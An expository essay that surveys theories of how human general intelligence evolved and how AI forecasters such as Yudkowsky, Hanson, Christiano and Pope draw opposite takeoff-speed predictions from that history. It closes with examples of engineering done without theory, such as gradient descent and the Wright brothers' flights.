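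The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives culture a larger role. He argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans owe their dominance mainly to cumulative culture, knowledge that grows over generations because each learns from the last and adds to it. One of his examples is an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Inuit of north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, and did not reinvent them even though they badly needed both. About forty years later they learned to make them again from Inuit who arrived from Baffin Island. Their brains had not changed in the meantime, so individual intelligence cannot explain why they lost these skills and then regained them.

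Henrich also thinks that culture changed our biology. Once a group had useful knowledge, genes that made people better at learning it would spread, and better learners could maintain still more knowledge. This resembles Deutsch's view that the brain evolved to preserve culture. It is hard to explain how the process began, because a large brain for learning is a waste until there is plenty to learn. Henrich recognises this start-up problem and offers several possible solutions, including life on the ground in larger groups, but there is little evidence for them.

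Recent experiments have also made the human case look less exceptional. In 2024 one team showed that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from trained bees, although none had solved it alone. Another showed that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill that no member of their group had discovered in three months. Other animals can therefore learn things that they fail to invent, but so far only humans have built up technology in this way over thousands of years.

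### Finding food or outwitting rivals

Culture explains how knowledge builds up, but as brains grew larger over evolution, their benefits for survival and reproduction had to outweigh their drawbacks in every generation. According to one family of theories, larger brains helped our ancestors find and process food. According to another, they helped our ancestors cooperate with other people or outwit them. Since rivals become cleverer too, competition could have set off an arms race.

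For decades researchers tested these theories by looking for correlations across species, and the results conflict. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* describes the support for ecological explanations as relatively weak. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that diet featured in all of its best models of primate brain size, but also found links with two measures of social life. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) used primates' daily travel distance as a sign of how hard it is to find food, and population density as a sign of social complexity. Distance predicted brain size better overall. Density mattered about as much for one region at the front of the brain and had no significant effect on another. Even a consistent correlation wouldn't show which caused which, because a species that evolved a large brain for some other reason might then be able to live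 in larger groups.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to avoid this problem with a simulation. The simulated females divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain acquires skills, which bring in energy through four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner used measurements of how much energy brain tissue needs, and searched for the mix of challenges that would produce human-sized brains and bodies.

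The best mix of challenges was 60% individuals alone against nature, 30% partners together against nature and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition between individuals set off arms races, but energy became so hard to obtain that large brains were no longer an advantage, or came with bodies smaller than ours.

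McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, welcomed the method. To understand racing cars, he wrote, one would use physics to work out which designs perform best, not correlate engine size with body shape. But he noted that some results depend on fine details, and that the model leaves out culture. That omission matters because human-sized brains evolved in the simulation only if further learning remained beneficial as skill increased. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might be the reason it did, since a young person with a store of inherited knowledge always has more to learn. The model's apparent support for an ecological explanation may therefore depend on culture.

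The percentages are also less certain than their precision suggests. The modellers chose three free proportions to match two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass, so a close fit is not surprising. The simulation also reproduces the length of human childhood and adolescence, which is a better test, although the modellers had adjusted some other settings by hand to fit patterns of growth. It does worse on dates, since González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared a later version with fossils and found that, in the model, the brains of *Homo heidelbergensis*, a large-brained species that lived in Africa and Europe, reached full size roughly a million years too early.

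That later version led González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, to conclude that selection never favoured large brains directly. It favoured more ovarian follicles late in development, which increased fertility, and brain size rose because the two traits were genetically linked. This result follows partly from his assumptions that every female has the same chance of surviving each year and that fertility depends only on follicles. In the model, a large brain still helps its owner to have more children, but only by supplying energy.

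### Language

The linguist Noam Chomsky and several colleagues regard language as the decisive change. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014) trace language to one operation, "merge", which joins two items into a unit. "Ate" and "marshmallows" make one unit, and adding "Wendy" makes a sentence. Because merge can apply to its own results, a finite vocabulary yields an unlimited number of sentences. Bolhuis and colleagues think merge appeared recently, which would explain why it has changed so little since. Some supporters of this view attribute merge to a single mutation.

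If they are right, a small genetic change could have had enormous effects, and the millions of years of brain growth before it were only preparation. But many linguists reject this account of grammar. *The interaction engine* (2022) attributes most of the complexity of language to cultural evolution. It attributes the biological part to many separate adaptations, including changes to breathing, hearing and vocal control. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an experiment in which people from the Amazon and the United States spontaneously grouped symbols into nested patterns. Macaques did so only after extra training, and crows did at least as well as the macaques. Children with better working memory were more likely to use the nested patterns.

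Language is also distinct from thought. Some adults who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and solve logic puzzles. But they learned those skills with the help of language, so these cases are better evidence about how an adult brain works than about whether a species without language could have developed arithmetic.

### Lewontin's argument that we will never know

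The geneticist Richard Lewontin thought the inquiry was probably hopeless. In a 1998 essay subtitled "questions we will never answer", he set out what an explanation by natural selection would require. The philosopher Downes explains in *Evolution of Mind(s)* that one would have to show that our remote ancestors differed in some mental ability, that the differences were heritable, and that those with more of the ability left more offspring because of it. Mental abilities and family sizes do not fossilise. We cannot run breeding experiments on people, and our closest living relatives have been evolving separately for millions of years.

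Lewontin also thought that anyone who calls language a by-product of a large brain must still show that a large brain was an advantage. Downes considers Lewontin too pessimistic about the field as a whole, but finds his skepticism useful against claims that go beyond their evidence.

Lewontin later joined Chomsky and six others in applying these standards to language. *The mystery of language evolution* (Hauser, Yang and colleagues, 2014) begins with a case in which biologists did have the evidence they needed. Male túngara frogs call with a whine and sometimes add "chucks". Larger males make lower chucks and fertilise more eggs, and the females' ears are well tuned to low chucks. Females of most related species have practically the same hearing, although their males never chuck, which shows that the hearing came first and the males evolved a call that exploited it. Biologists needed these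 living relatives to rule out the obvious explanation, that females evolved this hearing to find large males.

Human language has no such relatives. Hauser and colleagues conclude that animal communication is too different from language to help explain its origin, that fossils preserve nothing of grammar, and that nobody can trace a path from any gene to a feature of language. They also complain that mathematical models of language evolution usually assume the ability whose origin they are meant to explain. In their view, the basic questions about how language evolved remain as mysterious as ever.

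Their standard is demanding, partly because they define language as an internal computation that leaves no trace. Researchers who study toolmaking or memory have more evidence to use. Even so, the criticism applies to much of the work described so far, including the simulations of brain size, because a model can show that a cause would have been sufficient without showing that it was the actual cause.

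### What fossils, DNA and experiments have tested since

Researchers have since tested some narrower claims, including one about FOXP2, a gene that affects speech. In 2002, geneticists reported signs that natural selection had recently spread the human version of the gene, which many people took as a clue to the origin of language. In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and her colleagues repeated the analysis with a more diverse sample of people and found no evidence of recent selection. The earlier signal seems to have come from the choice of genomes in the 2002 study.

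Hauser and colleagues had wondered what human language genes would do in a developing ape brain. In 2020 a German and Japanese team did a similar experiment, putting ARHGAP11B, a brain-growth gene found only in the human lineage, into marmoset embryos. The fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. For ethical reasons the researchers did not let them be born, so nobody knows how such monkeys would behave.

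Ancient DNA shows which genetic changes we do not share with Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. A 2022 study found that the modern human version of one gene, TKTL1, led to more neurons in developing brain tissue than the Neanderthal version did. Other geneticists soon pointed out that a few people alive today carry the older version, so the newer one cannot be essential to a modern human mind.

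Fossil skulls help date when the human brain reached its modern size and shape. The earliest known members of our species, from Morocco about 300,000 years ago, already had brains as large as ours, but longer and lower. A 2018 study found that the modern rounded shape developed gradually and was complete only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. This counts against the idea that the modern brain appeared all at once, though a brain's shape reveals little about its wiring.

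Every human population has language, so the capacity for it is probably older than the first lasting split between populations. In 2025 the linguist Shigeru Miyagawa and his colleagues used genetic estimates of when that split happened to argue that the capacity existed by 135,000 years ago.

All this evidence is about what changed and when. It seldom shows why the people with the changes had more children, which was Lewontin's question. He may well be right that we will never have a complete answer.

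### Is there only one data point?

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call humans "an effectively single data point". That is fair for their question, because they want to know why brains tripled in size in one lineage, and the cause may have been peculiar to that lineage. But general intelligence comes in degrees, so if other animals have some of it, they are also evidence about how it arose.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the general factor. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland looked for a similar pattern across 62 primate species. They counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food, and corrected for how much scientists had studied each species. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and a single factor accounted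 for most of the variation. Species that scored high on this factor also had larger brains and learned faster in the laboratory. High scores seem to have evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

These comparisons between species do not show that individual animals have a general factor. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and his colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks, and the average was only about 0.19. Reader's team also relied on reports of what scientists happened to see animals do. A species with dexterous hands will produce more reports of tool use than an equally clever species without them.

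Evan MacLean and colleagues avoided that problem in 2014 by giving the same two tests of self-control to 567 animals from 36 species. In one test, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. Absolute brain size was the best predictor of success. Among primates, a varied diet also predicted success, but social group size did not.

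Two years later another team gave the tube test to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows. The ravens passed every trial, matching chimpanzees, whose brains are more than twenty times as large. A later study of pheasants found that birds did better if they had already encountered transparent barriers, so the test measures experience as well as self-control. Neuron counts may explain the ravens' success. Crows and parrots have such densely packed neurons that some species have as many in the forebrain as monkeys with much larger brains.

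Birds are an important case because our last common ancestor with them lived about 320 million years ago. They have no layered cortex like ours, but a region of their forebrain contains circuits that do similar work. Biologists have argued for more than a century about whether birds and mammals inherited these circuits from that ancestor. Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 compared the cells of bird and mammal brains, and one of them tracked development in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos. In birds and mammals, the neurons of similar sensory circuits form in different places, at different times and under the control of different genes. This suggests that the circuits evolved separately, but from some shared starting material, since the studies also found cell types common to both groups.

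The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably resembled a simple worm. An octopus has about half a billion neurons, most of them in its arms. Some octopuses carry coconut shells across the sea floor and later assemble them into a shelter. Most species live alone and die within a year or two, and the young never meet their parents. Their intelligence therefore did not come from culture or a busy social life.

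As Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, the selection effect does not undermine evidence from separate origins like these. But no bird or octopus has anything like cumulative technology, and these animals do not show how a lineage gets from cleverness to human intelligence.

Neanderthals come much closer. Their lineage separated from ours more than half a million years ago, and much of their brain growth came afterwards. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give an average brain size of 1,241 cubic centimetres for early Neanderthals in Spain about 400,000 years ago, and 1,600 to 1,700 for some later ones. Our own ancestors' brains also grew in that period, so very large brains evolved twice from a common ancestor.

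How Neanderthals used them is less clear. In 2014, Hauser and colleagues saw no firm evidence of modern behaviour in Neanderthals. Two years later, archaeologists reported that Neanderthals had broken up stalagmites about 176,000 years ago and arranged them in rings more than 300 metres inside a French cave at Bruniquel. Building the rings took planning and artificial light, but it does not prove that Neanderthals had language. They also had children with our ancestors, and most people alive today carry some of their DNA. Neanderthals are therefore a second case of the last stage of human evolution, but they share all the earlier stages with us.

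### How much of an origin account we have

The objection's second premise is true only in the sense that there is no agreed account of what caused human intelligence and how much each cause mattered. It would be false as a claim that we know almost nothing, since there is little dispute that brains tripled in size, that our ancestors reached very high neuron numbers on an ordinary primate brain plan, that they had to get enough energy to support those neurons, or that people now depend on knowledge no individual could work out alone.

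Many of the explanations are also compatible, because they answer different questions. Herculano-Houzel describes the brain's physical makeup, and Cantlon and Piantadosi describe what it allows a mind to do. They say their theory explains how human thinking differs, but that explaining why the difference evolved requires a further account, perhaps a cultural one. A richer diet could have supported more neurons, which could have made people better at learning from others, and what they learned could have improved the diet.

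Some of the disagreements are real, however. Researchers disagree about whether grammar needed a special biological change or whether general capacity and culture were enough. They also disagree about whether competition with other people made brains larger, which it did not in González-Forero and Gardner's simulation, and whether young children have a special gift for social learning or are just better learners in general. Experiments on living animals and children could settle the last question, but the other two depend more on events that left few traces.

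## Opposite predictions drawn from the same human history

Humans have come to build nuclear reactors since their lineage separated from that of chimpanzees, which still crack nuts with stones. Some AI forecasters have read this as evidence that machines will improve abruptly, others as evidence that they will improve gradually, and others as no evidence either way. We would expect this disagreement if the objection were right, because when nobody knows what caused the human leap, forecasters can choose whichever cause suits the prediction they already favour.

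Most of the argument is about the speed of what forecasters call takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses Bostrom's definition, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

### Better brains or better sharing

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question in a long series of blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving its own abilities.

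Yudkowsky started from what he calls optimization, the search for rare good designs among an enormous number of bad ones. For billions of years natural selection did nearly all of it. Other animals contributed little, because what a cat learns dies with it and a beaver cannot work out how to build a beehive. Humans could design things their ancestors had never needed and build on each other's designs, so they did in centuries what would have taken natural selection millions of years. Because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain design, Yudkowsky inferred that a modest improvement to a brain can enormously increase what its owner can do.

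Yudkowsky then argued that AI would add a feedback loop that human history lacked. Evolution improved brains and brains improved science, but scientists could not use their discoveries to redesign their own brains. An AI could rewrite itself repeatedly, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He compared this feedback to pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the speed is proportional to the distance x covered so far, then dx/dt = kx and the distance grows exponentially. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to take off.

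However, how long a takeoff lasts depends on k. The world economy also grows roughly exponentially, but takes about twenty years to double. We can't infer k from human evolution for a machine that rewrites its own code, because no human has ever done the equivalent. If better brains brought our ancestors steep returns, a fast takeoff is more plausible, but we still can't tell whether it would take days or decades.

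Hanson argued from economic history, in which he counted three sets of innovations that greatly raised the growth rate: those behind humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but the gains from farming and industry were more evenly shared. He attributed the difference mainly to how easily information leaked to rivals. Chimpanzees could not acquire a useful human mutation because genes rarely cross between species, whereas people can imitate their neighbours. He argued that no single AI system will get far ahead unless something stops developers from learning from each other.

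Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team build computer tools and use them to build better ones. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. He had seen further ahead than almost anyone, yet his team never came close to dominating its industry, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that this happened because good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

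Yudkowsky was astonished by the comparison, because a mouse leaves its user's brain as it was, while a self-improving AI would change the part that does the thinking. People could copy Engelbart's mouse, but they could not install an AI's better way of reasoning in their own heads, so the old barrier between species would return. This is a good reply about humans, but Hanson was also asking about rival AIs, which might well be able to use each other's improvements. Whether they get the chance depends on things like secrecy, theft and engineers who change employers, all of which we can study in the AI industry without knowing why human brains grew.

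### What counts as a similar case

The two men also disagreed about how to reason from so few cases. In a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson argued that every useful comparison ignores some details, and that which details matter depends on the question. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its length and conductivity to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. By this reasoning, a comparison between AI and farming is fair if it uses features relevant to growth. Hanson thought economists had already found those features, and that thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases.

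Yudkowsky replied in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that somebody has to choose the features, and that the choice depends on a view about causes. We could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the deaths of other people who drank it. We could also predict it from what the poison does where nerves meet muscles, even if nobody had ever drunk it. Yudkowsky thought that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI as one kind of event nearly assumed Hanson's conclusion.

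Yudkowsky is right that a good causal model can handle something new, which is a serious problem for the objection. If we understand the parts, a single past case, or none, may be enough. But the hemlock prediction relies on chemistry that people have tested many times, and Yudkowsky had no comparably tested laws of how intelligence responds to redesign. Cegłowski had this gap in mind when he compared the study of minds to alchemy. Hanson's economics was better tested, but on economies whose workers all had human brains.

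In another post, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who have watched the whole of evolution but never seen an intelligent creature. One suggests that hominids may some day design complex machines within centuries. The other objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing this, and that chimpanzees, who have 95% of the same genes, should do 95% as well. The second observer's reasoning is sensible, but the conclusion is wrong. The story gives us a reason not to dismiss a prediction because it sounds absurd. It doesn't show that AI will be another such surprise, since anyone could write a similar dialogue about an invention that never worked.

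### What evolution was selecting for

Hanson expected the first general AIs to be copies of human brains. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, which makes his version of the argument less relevant. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it online in September 2021.

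Christiano accepts that humans overtook chimpanzees abruptly. He points out that a chimpanzee's success in life hardly depends on science, technology or accumulated culture, so there was little selection for the abilities behind them. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unused for millions of years. Once the abilities began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, they improved quickly. But AI developers want useful systems from the start and will adopt each improvement as they find it, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

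Christiano turned this into a prediction that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% he gave as the recent rate. His gradual takeoff would therefore still be much faster than anything in economic history.

Yudkowsky answered that it makes no difference what evolution was selecting for. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned an ape with ordinary ape abilities into one that could eventually do nuclear physics. He argued that designs must therefore exist in which a small change adds a great deal of generality, and that AI developers might come across one. He compared this to two nuclear reactors that would look almost identical to an inspector. In one, each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, and after 10,000 rounds the reaction has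 shrunk to about one part in 22,000 of its original size. In the other, each neutron leads to 1.001 new ones, and the reaction has grown about 22,000 times.

Christiano replied that a system able to transform itself in a day would come years after one that could do so in a month, and the slower system would have changed the world first. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when the two were making progress at about the same rate, just as cultural evolution must have overtaken biological evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when in our ancestors' history that had happened. Nobody can say, but a better account of how human general intelligence arose would help. Christiano's comparison looks good if culture overtook biology over a million years, and Yudkowsky's looks good if it happened within a few thousand years of some change in the brain.

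In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Christiano's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that some simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gave a probability of 50%. The second is that AI developers will keep finding and using all the simple, powerful changes to their systems, which he gave 30%. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%, though Ngo stressed that his numbers were very rough. The second assumption also seems too strict, because Christiano can allow developers to miss some good ideas, provided that few of them would cause a large jump when found.

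Ngo also explained how an abrupt gain could occur even under steady selection. Suppose each generation copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average, the first failure then comes at copy number 1/(1 − p), which is the tenth copy if p is 90%, the twentieth if it is 95% and the hundredth if it is 99%. Culture could therefore suddenly become worth having for a species whose memory and social skills improve at a constant rate. If that is what happened to our ancestors, an AI might also improve suddenly when it gains a missing skill that combines with those it already has.

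His best objection is that developers may train a system on whatever they can measure and hope that other abilities follow. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to predict text, and its more useful skills were by-products, much as science was a by-product of evolution. Developers now also train models directly on tasks such as programming, which is closer to what Christiano described.

The claim that evolution did not select for science can also lead to a far more dramatic forecast. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), developers could optimise an AI for research itself, and it could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a five-year-old branch of mathematics. The paper projects that AI research capability will grow by a factor of between ten billion and a hundred trillion in the ten years after AI reaches human parity. This is compatible with Christiano's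 view, since growth can be both smooth and enormous. But this is growth in research capacity, and discoveries may not keep pace if experiments are slow or the easy results run out.

Evidence from AI systems may be a better guide than evidence from apes to whether AI will improve in sudden jumps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes thresholds as the best argument for a jump. For instance, asking a language model to reason step by step helps only once the model is large enough. Yet the average performance of models that reason this way improves smoothly with size, and the paper concludes that the evidence for roughly continuous progress is fairly strong.

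### Learning that dies with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that forecasters should stop using human evolution as evidence about the speed of AI progress. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad jump in an AI's abilities. People who expect one often say that evolution slowly produced human brains, which then advanced much faster than evolution did, and that AI training could produce a system that outpaces its training in the same way.

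Pope thinks humans leapt ahead because culture let them keep some of what each generation learned, a cause that AI training does not share. Evolution wastes almost everything an animal learns, because only its genes carry over when it dies. He supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of what people learn, and each update contributes as much as an evolutionary step, culture will advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

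AI developers spend most of their computing power on training a few large models directly, and they keep the results. They do not waste learning on that scale, so there is no large store of discarded learning for a future model to recover.

This explanation works only if the loss of learning held other animals back. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, as the experiments with bumblebees and chimpanzees showed, and young beavers can inherit a dam. Animals may have passed on so little because they had too little worth passing on, or because ideas began to accumulate only when each one reached, on average, more than one new learner. That would be a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor, and AI systems that learn from each other might cross one of their own. Biologists cannot yet rule out such a threshold, so Pope's "no evidence" is too strong, though he has given good reasons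 to treat the human leap as weak evidence.

He also thinks AI progress could speed up sharply if AI systems did AI research or gathered new data to train on. Neither possibility depends on what happened to our ancestors.

Pope has argued elsewhere that forecasters should pay more attention to how individual people learn. General intelligence evolved once in our lineage, but billions of people have each grown up with a somewhat different brain and different experiences. We can observe this learning today and even experiment on it, whereas the conditions our ancestors evolved in are gone. In thinking about how a learner's values come from its training, he initially gave human learning about 60% of the weight and human evolution about 4%, but later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning. A person who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a world without them, even after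 becoming very powerful, which Pope sees as a hint that values can survive a large increase in ability.

The larger sample is useful for questions about learning, such as how rewards shape values, how much practice a skill takes or whether training in one subject helps with another. It is much less useful for predicting the effects of changing the learner's design, because all those people have nearly the same design. We could not learn what a brain ten times larger could do by studying a billion more childhoods. Even on values the evidence is limited, because people inherit similar tendencies, such as enjoying company or fearing pain, that a machine need not have.

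### A step that may happen only once

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), rejects the idea that AI will be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. He says humans gained symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next, both of which chimpanzees lack entirely. The step from no science to some science can happen only once, so a superintelligence could have better physics than ours but could not repeat the change from having none.

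Vinding adds that most of the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees opened long after their lineages split. Early humans presumably had roughly our potential for mathematics but no one to teach it to them. If that is right, comparing a modern engineer with a chimpanzee greatly exaggerates what a change in the brain can do by itself. He therefore doubts that an improvement inside one machine would suddenly put it far ahead of everyone else.

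He also thinks future minds would be less mysterious to us than we are to animals. He quotes Hanson's remark that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, which humans can already do. The writer Ramez Naam points out that we can calculate limits on a computer the size of a solar system, including how long a signal takes to travel from one star to another. This directly counters the claim that nothing constrains talk of godlike powers, but it would not help us predict what the computer would do next.

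Vinding's argument is weaker on power. Even if no further step from zero to one exists, differences of degree can be decisive. Societies with rifles and steamships conquered others whose members had equally good brains and rich languages. If accumulated knowledge gave humans their power, a machine that accumulated it faster could gain power in the same way. No one could have named language as the missing step before it existed, so we should not be too confident that no other such step remains.

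### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky has long argued that people exaggerate the gap between ordinary and brilliant humans. A mouse and a chimpanzee have very different brains, while Einstein's brain was nearly the same as anybody else's. So an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might take another ten to match an average person, and then match Einstein the next day.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, found this convincing until he saw data collected by Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts. In several fields, programs had spent decades passing from the level of a weak human to that of the best. Later pages from the project, including AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), give these figures:

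| Task | Range crossed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | 20 years |
| Classifying images | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

The board games count against the idea that AI will always go from average to brilliant overnight. But the time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the pace of development as well as the width of the range. Vinding notes that computing power grew about a millionfold, or twenty doublings, while chess programs advanced from novice to champion. Twenty doublings take forty years at one every two years, but only ten at one every six months. The image classifiers also show that a crossing can be quick.

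Chess ratings provide a measure that does not depend on time. A novice is rated about 800, the highest human rating is 2,882, and Vinding cites an estimate of about 3,600 for perfect play. On this scale the best human is much closer to perfection than to a novice. But chess is probably a draw when both sides play perfectly, which limits how badly a player who makes few mistakes can lose, and science and business have no such limit.

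Outside games, which gap in intelligence looks larger can depend on whether we subtract or divide. One crude measure compares an animal's brain size with what we would expect for its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger if we subtract (5 points against 2), but the gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger if we divide (a factor of 5 against a factor of 3). Brock's complaint that intelligence has no natural unit applies to both sides.

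Alexander considers several reasons why the human range might look wide. One, suggested by Grace, is harmful mutations. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. If much human variation comes from such damage, it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to surpass Einstein. Another possibility is that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average stays within the human range for years. A third is that our brains are badly suited to chess. Alexander compares a weak player to a child who owns a powerful computer but can use it only to build a slow calculator inside the game Minecraft.

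Alexander thought the best explanation was that humans are so far above other animals that even the differences between people are large. If so, a steadily improving program would need a long time to cross the human range. But evolution would also have increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design works. He compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

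### Which answers depend on an origin account

Some of these disagreements would remain even if biologists agreed on what caused human intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts Christiano's point that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. They disagree about whether AI developers could produce a similar leap by accident, which is a question about AI design. The cultural explanation does not lead to a single forecast either. Hanson used the spread of ideas to predict broad, gradual progress, while Pope used culture to argue that the human case provides almost no evidence about AI.

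The case for a fast takeoff has also come to depend less on comparisons between humans and apes. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the main argument is that AI systems will automate AI research and compress years of progress into weeks or months, possibly inside a laboratory before the wider economy changes much. An account of how human intelligence arose could make this more or less plausible, but observing how much AI systems speed up research tests it more directly.

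The objection is therefore strongest against forecasts of how fast machine intelligence will improve, and only those that use the human leap as evidence. Knowing how human intelligence arose could also help us estimate how far machine intelligence could rise, by explaining why human brains stopped growing. If they stopped because larger brains needed too much energy or made childbirth too difficult, those limits would not constrain a machine. But if extra brain tissue had stopped being useful, a machine might face the same problem.

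| Question | What we can judge without an origin account | What an origin account could change |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Human-level general intelligence can exist, because humans have it. | Very little, unless the cause turned out to be something no machine could have. |
| Height | Physics and the theory of computation set limits on any mind. | Whether the human level reflects limits peculiar to animals or diminishing returns that machines would also face. |
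| Speed | We can measure how fast AI improves and how much AI contributes to its own development. | A small brain change with large effects would favour abrupt progress, and a slow build-up of culture would favour gradual progress. If the leap came from a change in selection or an end to lost learning, it is a poor guide to AI. |
| Power | People with similar brains have held very unequal power, so knowledge, tools and numbers matter. | How much one mind could do alone: more if better individual brains made humans dominant, less if cooperation and inherited knowledge did. |

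## Machines built before their principles were understood

Engineers often build things they do not understand, and Yudkowsky and Soares use this to answer people who doubt that anyone could build a superhuman AI. They point out that neither natural selection nor AI training required anyone to understand intelligence. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, they say that understanding "may or may not be helpful in practice" but is not necessary.

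Natural selection is a weaker example than AI development. It proves that a process without understanding can produce general intelligence, but we cannot tell how much luck it needed, because we would not be here to ask if it had failed. AI developers, by contrast, have trained thousands of systems, so we can see how often their method works.

That method is gradient descent, which adjusts a program's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors. For each parameter, the computer calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a single parameter, w, and should output 10 when the input is 2. If w starts at 3, the output is 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error is 4(2w − 10), or −16, so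 increasing w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to 3.8, the output becomes 7.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. The same procedure trains large language models, which have billions of parameters and learn to predict text.

Engineers choose a neural network's layout, training data and measure of error, but nobody has to decide what each parameter is for. Engineers have learned a lot by trial and error about which choices work. They still have no theory that would let them predict, before training, everything the finished model will be able to do. Builders of earlier machines often lacked such a theory too.

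### Flight

In May 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders, that buzzards seemed to recover their balance "by a torsion of the tips of the wings". He and his brother Orville gave their own gliders wings that the pilot could twist. Orville later played down the influence of birds, writing in 1941 that he could not think of anything the brothers had first learned from them. He compared watching birds to learning magic from a magician, because you see how the trick works only once you know what to look for.

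The Wright brothers could not learn from birds how big a wing to build, so they used the standard formula, in which lift equals k × S × V² × C. S is the area of the wing, V is its speed through the air, C depends on its shape and angle, and k is a constant for air pressure. The accepted value of k, 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), dated from the eighteenth century. In 1901 their new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel out of a wooden box and measured the lift of scores of miniature wings. They also worked out from their glider trials that k was nearer 0.0033, so the accepted figure overstated lift by about half. Their 1902 glider, designed with the new numbers, flew well, and in December 1903 they flew a powered aeroplane.

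The Wright brothers built their airplane without a theory of why wings produce lift. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia were working one out in the same decade, but the Wrights did not use it. No one knew how birds had evolved flight, either. Biologists still disagree about whether the ancestors of birds first took off from the ground or from trees, and aircraft designers have never needed the answer.

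Some eminent people expected all such attempts to fail. Popular lists of bad predictions attribute to the physicist Lord Kelvin the claim that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, usually without a source. A better-documented remark comes from an 1896 letter, in which he wrote that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, uses Kelvin's mistake to warn lesser scientists against calling a technical proposal unworkable.

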